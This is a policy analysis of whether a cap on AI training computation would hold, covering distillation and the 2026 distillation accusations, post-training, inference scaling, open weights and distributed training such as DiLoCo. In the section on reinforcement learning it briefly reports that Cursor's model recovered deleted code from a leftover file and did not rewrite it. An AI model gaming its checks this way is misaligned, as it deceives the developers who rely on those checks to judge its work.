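If extra researchers can replace experiments, limits on computation will do little to slow the search for better algorithms. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back progress however much there is of the other.

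*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how easily researchers and computation could replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so the paper looked at how far the companies shifted from researchers to computation. Its first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily.

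Their second model assumes that useful experiments must grow with the frontier, so it counts experiments like this:

number of experiments = research computation ÷ computation of a frontier run

The elasticity was then about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. Both estimates come from the same 27 yearly observations, and the data are poor. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computation was a third of training computation at every company in every year.

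The second model is less reassuring if the size of training runs is capped. If research computation grows 3.3-fold a year and frontier runs grow fivefold, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run falls by a third each year. If a cap stops the runs from growing, that number rises 3.3-fold a year instead. So even if experiments are the bottleneck, the cap would gradually ease that constraint, at least for research into models of the legal size. A limit on the total number of chips wouldn't have this effect.

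### When AI systems do the research

Under a cap, a company could still use many copies of its existing models to look for better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways this search could speed up. More efficient models do more research on the same chips, and more capable ones take over tasks that only people could do before. The paper leaves open whether a shortage of computation for experiments or training would stop the process.

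*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI progress now speeds up AI research. By its calculation, for progress to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training computation, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been around 9 per cent, though it has been rising. The two leading models were two points apart on the index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

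Both percentages are rough. The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and nobody outside the companies knows how much computation they use for AI researchers. Even with a figure below the threshold, AI could shorten the halving time considerably without setting off a self-reinforcing acceleration.

There are signs of such help. According to Epoch AI, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. But Epoch AI also argues that millions of automated researchers would struggle to divide up their work and combine the results, so research wouldn't speed up in proportion to their number.

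The effect of a cap depends on the kind of progress as well as its speed. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could improve training data by trying many versions and testing the resulting models. Data gave the larger gain in Patel and Han's small experiments, and this trial and error fits easily under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Past rates of progress could therefore be too low for a capped world, even after removing the gains that came from larger runs, because they come from years when people did nearly all the research.

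## Training a new model on the outputs of an existing one

A developer who wants to match an existing model can save a lot of work through distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the answers of the existing one (the teacher). Distillation is probably the strongest reason to doubt that large training runs are a chokepoint, because it lets followers catch up cheaply. But someone must already have trained the teacher, and the student needs its own pretraining, which cost comparisons often leave out.

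### How a student learns

The developer collects questions on the skills it wants the new model to have and sends them to the existing model, which writes answers, often with its reasoning. The developer throws out the bad answers, for instance by running any programs the existing model wrote to see if they work. Training software then adjusts the new model's weights to make each token of the remaining answers more likely. This is the same next-token training as in pretraining, but on a small amount of very useful text.

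A developer who has the teacher's weights can learn more from each token. Suppose the teacher is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and everything else 2 per cent (invented numbers). The developer can train the student to match all of these by minimising:

loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. A developer who sees only text gets one word, usually "Canberra", and minimises −log q for that word. The two losses are the same when averaged over many samples, so the student can eventually learn as much from text, but it needs many more answers. Commercial services reveal few probabilities or none, so outsiders mostly have to work from text.

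*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers also using stronger models in less direct ways, to remove errors from training data and to grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

### From copying style to copying skill

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models hardly improved on tests of knowledge and programming unless the training replies covered very similar tasks. They had copied ChatGPT's confident style but not its abilities. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

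DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025. It had trained DeepSeek-V3 further to reason at length before answering, and called the result R1. It then trained six smaller models, which Alibaba and Meta had released for anyone to download, on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them with reasoning. The smaller models learned from text alone. The table gives the scores in DeepSeek's R1 paper for R1 and four of the smaller models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen models. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions with four options each.

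| Model | Pretraining FLOP | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion student | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion student | 1.6 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion student | 0.9 × 10^24 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion student | 0.2 × 10^24 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The pretraining figures for the student models are estimates from the usual formula. They are based on Alibaba's report that it used up to 18 trillion tokens, plus another trillion tokens of mathematical text for the two smallest models.

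DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model using reinforcement learning, without another model's outputs. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the version trained on another model's outputs.

These results don't quite overturn the 2023 finding. The 2025 student models started from much better base models, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended, and they learned from worked reasoning instead of short chat replies. On the science questions, the smallest student still scored only a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

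Tests in 2026 confirmed that a new model learns more from an existing model's full reasoning than from summaries of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained student models on the output of its model Claude Opus 4.8. A student that got the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a test of repairing real software, while one that got only summaries scored 71.8 per cent. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage in coding and defensive security. Both companies sell access to these models but try to hide their exact reasoning.

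### What a student costs

People often quote only the cost of the last step. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student called s1 on 1,000 reasoning examples from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour, and raised the base model's AIME score from 27 to 50 per cent. The base model, another version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, had cost several million dollars to pretrain.

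DeepSeek's largest Qwen student shows how much this changes the comparison. CNAS cites an estimate that R1's fine-tuning examples came to 6.4 billion tokens, and DeepSeek used the same examples for the students. The calculation below assumes that training went through them twice, and uses the same prices and chip speeds as the earlier one for DeepSeek-V3.

| Step | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
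| Teacher: pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.9 million |
| Teacher: further training to make R1 | 147,000 chip-hours, as DeepSeek reported | $0.3 million |
| Student: pretraining | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.2 million |
| Student: teacher writes the examples | 4.7 × 10^20 FLOP | $700 |
| Student: training on the examples | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | $3,700 |

Including pretraining, the student and its teacher each cost about $5.2 million. The student looks roughly 1,200 times cheaper only if we count just the two steps specific to it, which cost about $4,400. The $700 figure for generating answers is too low because it omits the ones DeepSeek discarded, but even ten attempts for every answer kept would raise it to only $7,000.

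DeepSeek didn't have to pay for the student's pretraining, because Alibaba had already done it and released the weights. The $4,400 is therefore a fair estimate of the cost for anyone who can download a good base model, but far too low for a developer who has to start from random weights. Smaller students take less computation to train but perform worse. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter student took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining the teacher, and would be legal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

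*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) compares distillation with ordinary pretraining. If the teacher already exists, or will have many students, distillation can produce a better student with the same amount of computation, up to a limit. If a developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining is usually the better choice. Distillation therefore reduces the computation needed to spread existing abilities to other models, but not the computation needed to create those abilities in the first place.

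### Students that overtake their teachers

A student model can do better than its teacher without a new source of knowledge. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem in three attempts out of ten. If the developer keeps only the correct solutions and trains the student on those, the student may learn to succeed more often than the teacher. This filtering can't help with problems the teacher never solves.

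Reinforcement learning can further improve a student model. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to train DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 72.6 to 82.2 per cent, above R1's 79.8. On a programming test it remained slightly behind R1, scoring 63.0 per cent against 65.9.

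Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, was trained largely on text written by other models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft had GPT-4o criticise and revise its own drafts, added carefully chosen human writing, and trained phi-4 further on comparisons between better and worse answers. Phi-4 scored 56 per cent on GPQA, compared with 51 for GPT-4o. But on a test of short factual questions it got 3 per cent right, compared with 39 for GPT-4o. Its pretraining took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 wouldn't have prevented it.

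These students surpassed their teachers in mathematics and science, where a developer can check answers or write good exercises. None did so in every area, because a small model has little room for obscure facts. Finding security flaws is also a skill with checkable answers, so a student might surpass its teacher at that too.

### The accusations of 2026

Distillation became an international dispute in 2026. In February OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using it to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek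 for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used services that resell access. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

The numbers grew over the summer. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory, which called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

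China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a normal practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. The company denied that R1 had learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used in pretraining contained some text those models had written.

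Large-scale distillation probably took place, since several American companies reported it separately. It is much less certain how much it helped. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and argues that even a third of this would far exceed R1's fine-tuning set. But the exchanges weren't evenly divided. At the same average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's fine-tuning set. MiniMax's would contain 120 to 325 billion, which could matter a good deal.

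The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1's release in January 2025. They might have helped train later versions, but not the original ones. The agencies have a stronger argument that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading if it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

Measuring how much distillation contributes to these companies' progress would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS expects this to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the companies has the data. CNAS argues that competitive companies wouldn't spend so much on distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but not to think it accounts for most of their progress.

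### Attempts to stop it

The US government has relied mostly on warnings. On 22 April a House committee approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that distil American models without permission, and the next day the White House promised in a memorandum to help developers defend themselves. Officials threatened sanctions in July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist for distillation. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee recommended penalising such companies.

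Developers have done more to limit distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company's defences cut harvested data by 90 to 99 per cent. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's internal attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. These are large improvements, but a distiller may not need much data. One per cent of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba is still 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Such defences also cannot protect a model whose weights are public.

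### Does distillation get around the chokepoint?

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) raises the possibility that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales. Anthropic, which supports those limits, draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that Chinese progress depends partly on American models and that distilling at scale itself takes advanced chips. Both views can be right, because the American model does some of the work on American chips, which reduces the computation a Chinese developer needs, but the developer still has to train its own model.

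Recent events suggest that chips still matter even to companies accused of heavy distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Z.ai's next model to both new chip rules and stronger defences against distillation, so that case doesn't show which matters more.

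Distillation weakens the chokepoint for a follower without removing it. The delay before a follower matches a leading model can be short. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

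A frontier training run is still largely a chokepoint for developing the world's most capable model, because there is no stronger model to copy. Training a new model on an existing model's outputs depends on the existing model much as nuclear weapons simulation depends on data from past tests. However, weapons laboratories keep their data secret, while AI companies sell their models' outputs to the public.

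A training cap would therefore still let followers train models within the cap on the outputs of existing ones, so its effect would depend heavily on which models already existed when it began. A single violation could also undermine it. If one developer secretly trained a much stronger model and then offered it to customers or published its weights, many others could train on its outputs without breaking the cap themselves.

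## Improving an existing model after its main training run

A developer can make an existing model much better with a few per cent of the computation used in the original run, and sometimes with no further training. Whether a training cap would prevent this depends on what it counts. Some developers now use as much computation for later training as for pretraining, or more, so a cap that counted only pretraining would leave out much of the training.

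### Weights, computation and what a cap would count

In fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further on a smaller or narrower dataset, such as code or examples of someone using a web browser. The software adjusts the weights the same way as in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can check. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the programming software company Cursor, describes one way the company creates such tasks. An AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model in training has to rewrite it, and the program's tests show whether it succeeded. The checks aren't perfect, and in one case the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover file instead of rewriting it.

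The third way doesn't change the weights. A user can let the model reason for longer, take the most common of many answers, or connect the model to tools such as a search engine.

| Method | Changes the weights? | Counts towards a training cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, if the cap adds up all the training behind a model; otherwise only if the run itself is large |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | As for fine-tuning, but the rule must say whether the model's attempts count |
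| Longer reasoning or tools | No | No |

In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If the developer trains once on each of the model's attempts, generating them takes about a quarter of the total computation.

### Early evidence that small changes help a lot

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving finished models and put the gains in a common unit:

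compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The gain from improving a model is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the original model and C′ is what an unimproved model would need to perform as well as the improved one. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

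| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Learning to use a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
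| Learning to follow instructions from human feedback | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. But the gain of 3,900 in the last row is for one kind of task. It doesn't make a model 3,900 times better in general, whereas more pretraining tends to help with almost everything. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other papers and had low confidence in each individual estimate.

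In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science and mathematics questions, without using much more computation in training.

### A post-training run one thirtieth the size of the original

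Suppose a developer has a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and gives it a further 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The table uses the same chip speed and price as the earlier estimates for DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume it achieves 5 to 20 per cent of the chips' peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining.

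| | Original run | Post-training run | Post-training as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 3.3% |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 25% | 12.5% | |
| Chip-hours | 2.2 million | 148,000 | 6.7% |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $4.4 million | $300,000 | 6.7% |

DeepSeek did something close to this when it turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. About 101,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours it reported for that work went to R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this training raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A post-training run about 3 per cent the size of the main run can therefore take a model from poor to very good at competition mathematics.

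R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, so part of the improvement requires more computation each time a user asks a question. The model sometimes mixed languages within an answer and was weak at general writing. DeepSeek corrected both problems with more training on other kinds of data.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gave a higher estimate for R1's reinforcement learning, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP or 20 per cent of pretraining. It is hardly plausible that the chips did that much in 147,000 chip-hours, because they would have had to run at three quarters of their peak speed. The same article describes a reinforcement learning run of about 10^23 FLOP, which Nvidia used to improve a model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The run used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the base model's pretraining, and the resulting model scored about as well as R1. But Nvidia had first fine-tuned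 the model on R1's reasoning, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of the improvement.

A second run of the same size would probably help less. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning computation raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the computation would add only about 5 points.

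A cap of 10^24 FLOP on each run would allow a post-training run ten times as large as this one. If the cap covered all the computation used to produce a model's weights, this model would already be over the limit, and the treaty would need a rule on whether anyone could train it further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement addresses this with a separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP.

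### Later training can be the larger part

Reinforcement learning used little computation in early 2025 because it was new. OpenAI used ten times as much computation on it for o3 as for o1, which had come out four months earlier. Epoch AI predicted in May 2025 that, if this growth continued, reinforcement learning would use as much computation as the largest training runs within about a year. xAI reportedly reached that scale in summer 2025 with Grok 4, using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, or roughly 10^26 FLOP.

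OpenAI also seems to have relied on post-training for a long time. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training produced 18 months of progress. The report, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed, would help explain why GPT-5 needed less training computation than GPT-4.5.

Cursor's coding models are a better-documented case. The company started with Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had released, and trained it further, first on code and then by reinforcement learning. The table combines results from Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) and its product page, *Composer*. Both tests measure work on realistic computing tasks.

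| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (starting point) | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 69.3% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 77.8% |

Composer 2.5 roughly matched one of Anthropic's leading models on these tests without a new base model. The first row comes from Cursor's own testing. Moonshot reported higher scores for Kimi K2.5, 50.8 and 73.0 per cent. By those scores, Composer 2 would show almost no gain over Kimi K2.5 on the second test.

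Cursor's additional training accounted for 85 per cent of the computation behind Composer 2.5, nearly six times as much as Moonshot used to make the starting model. An inspector who counted only pretraining would therefore miss most of the computation behind Composer 2.5 and might not look at Cursor at all.

### How much the base model matters

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Some think it only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Supporting this view, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models solved as many problems as their improved versions when both had many attempts. But Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine existing skills into new ones.

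Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question with chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, this second stage of training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could also bring out correct moves the model had almost never chosen, but it strengthened some wrong moves too.

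The base model still mattered a great deal. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it played after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small language model trained on mathematics. Cursor saw the pattern with code when it gave three versions of a model different amounts of extra pretraining, then identical reinforcement learning.

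Pretraining FLOP alone doesn't show how strong a base model is. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model had about as much pretraining computation as V3, but it reached only 47 per cent on AIME after a similar number of reinforcement learning steps. V3's far larger total parameter count may be part of the reason, but the two models also differed in their data.

The best way to divide computation between the two stages isn't settled. For the smallest model in one of the chess comparisons, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total computation grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share first rises and then falls in a simplified mathematical model. Neither study comes close to the size of a frontier run.

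Cursor still seems to think a better base model is worth training. After its success with Kimi K2.5, the company began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. A cap would prevent this run if it exceeded the limit, and developers would have to improve existing base models instead. The experience with GPT-4o suggests that they could keep making progress this way for a year or two, at least in areas with checkable answers.

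### Ord's argument about inference

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that longer reasoning could undermine rules based on training computation. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times more inference.

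Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining. Four such steps would be worth between 3^4 and 10^4, or 81 to 10,000 times more pretraining, so the thousandfold gain in the example is within the range. It is also surprisingly cheap for a single question. If DeepSeek-V3 normally writes 1,000 tokens, then 10,000 times as many is 10 million tokens:

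2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP

That takes about one chip-hour, or roughly $2, at the efficiency assumed above for reinforcement learning. A company couldn't afford to answer a billion questions this way, but someone who wanted help with one dangerous project could.

Ord notes, however, that current techniques often reach a limit beyond which more inference doesn't help, although companies keep finding ways to raise that limit. Models trained with more computation can also reason for longer, so the most capable models will probably still be the ones with the most training. For these reasons Ord doesn't recommend abandoning training thresholds. Regulators could give models large inference budgets during testing, or apply a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, to models specially trained for long reasoning.

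In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart, which plot AIME scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning and for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The slope for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so the same gain would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times as much compute. Developers could manage such increases only while they were starting from very small runs. If Ord is right, most later gains from reasoning models will have to come from longer answers, which a training cap doesn't cover.

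Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's computation axis and there are few data points. Better methods can also make reinforcement learning much more efficient, and reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference.

Epoch AI's other objection is that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 per cent on a hard mathematics test. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. This makes a training cap less reliable, because longer reasoning becomes a cheaper substitute for more training.

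Developers can also use inference to produce training data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself, using a search of many possible moves to play better than it could without one. DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process. After 40 days, it played at a professional level even without the search. Ord had not seen a company do this successfully with a language model by October 2025, but any cap would need to count the inference used to produce training data. Ord reads the EU's AI Act as already counting it.

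### When the weights are already public

A company that keeps its weights private can decide who improves its model. Once it publishes them, anyone with enough chips can fine-tune a copy, apply reinforcement learning or let it reason for longer, and the company has no practical way to take the copies back. Cursor had permission to use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 under a commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026), but it didn't need Moonshot's help to change the weights. Someone planning a cyberattack could change them without asking for permission.

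The open models available for further training are not far behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026) measures the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

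Other measures give a somewhat longer delay. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute put the delay at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models and found a similar delay.

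All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the frontier may be further ahead. They also measure open models roughly as released, before anyone else had improved them. A cap that began now would leave the public with models three to seven months behind the best commercial ones, and with every method in this section for improving them.

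## Splitting a training run across many sites

A training cap is easier to enforce if every large run needs one enormous data centre. Until recently, every large run did need one, because the chips had to exchange data constantly over very fast links. Newer methods need much less communication, so a developer can split one run across several distant sites. The run still takes at least as much computation as before.

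### Why the chips had to be close together

Developers usually divide a run by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the data. After every step, the groups average their proposed changes to the weights so that all the copies stay identical. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes chips updating one another several times a second. No group can continue until the averages arrive, so a slow link leaves expensive chips idle.

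Suppose two sites are training a model with 70 billion parameters, and the calculations for each step take 20 seconds. If each site sends one 16-bit number per parameter, the exchange comes to:

7 × 10^10 × 16 bits ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 bits, or 1,120 gigabits

In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) give speeds of up to 3,200 gigabits per second for links inside a data centre and 0.5 to 4 for their own links between distant sites. The table uses 3,200 and 1, and assumes the chips wait during each exchange.

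| When the sites exchange changes | Average data per step | Delay per step, data-centre link | Delay per step, internet link | Time chips spend working, internet link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 1,120 gigabits | 0.35 seconds | 19 minutes | 2% |
| After every 100 steps | 11 gigabits | Under 0.01 seconds | 11 seconds | 64% |
| After every 500 steps | 2.2 gigabits | Under 0.001 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 90% |
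| After every 500 steps, using 4-bit numbers | 0.6 gigabits | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 97% |

Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over typical home links, with an exchange after every step, would take 5,000 years.

### Methods that communicate rarely

The lower rows of the table describe a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps. It then works out how far its weights have moved, and the sites average the results:

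average change = (1/k) × Σ (shared weights − weights at site i)

Here k is the number of sites. The training software uses the average to update the shared weights, carrying over some of the movement from earlier rounds. Each site then starts the next round from the updated weights.

Unlike in ordinary training, the copies drift apart between exchanges. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that this drift did little harm in small models. With eight groups of chips and a model of 150 million parameters, their method reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02. Ordinary training on the same amount of data reached a slightly worse 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Exchanging changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

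Adding more sites makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that a developer using eight groups of chips instead of one would need 1.5 times as much computation to get an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the computation needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much as a single site, though nobody has tried anything close to that many.

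Later versions reduce both the data sent between sites and the time spent waiting. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes sending the model's weights in pieces while training continues. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also lets fast sites continue without waiting for slow ones. A central program merges whichever updates have arrived and gives more weight to those from sites that have processed more data.

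*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that eight simulated data centres needed links of 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. In a real run, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than ordinary training could manage over the same links. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), calls this speed comparison "somewhat contrived" because the team had made no effort to get more than the minimum bandwidth. More usefully, it reports that models of up to 9 billion parameters trained on eight groups of chips scored about as well as ordinarily trained ones, so the 1.5-fold penalty may not be permanent.

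### Pooling chips over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two kinds of distributed training that people often confuse: a large company linking its own data centres, and many smaller owners pooling their chips over the internet. Pooled runs are tiny by comparison, though they get much of the attention.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, organised a pooled run called INTELLECT-1 in October and November 2024. It trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 machines with eight chips each worked at once, in as many as eight data centres on three continents. The machines trained separately for 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged their updates to the model. When all the machines were in the United States, the exchange took less than two minutes, so the chips spent 96 per cent of their time working.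 When the machines were spread around the world, it took nearly eight minutes and that share fell to 83 per cent. Training could continue as machines joined and left, but when four out of twelve dropped out at once, Jaghouar and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint.

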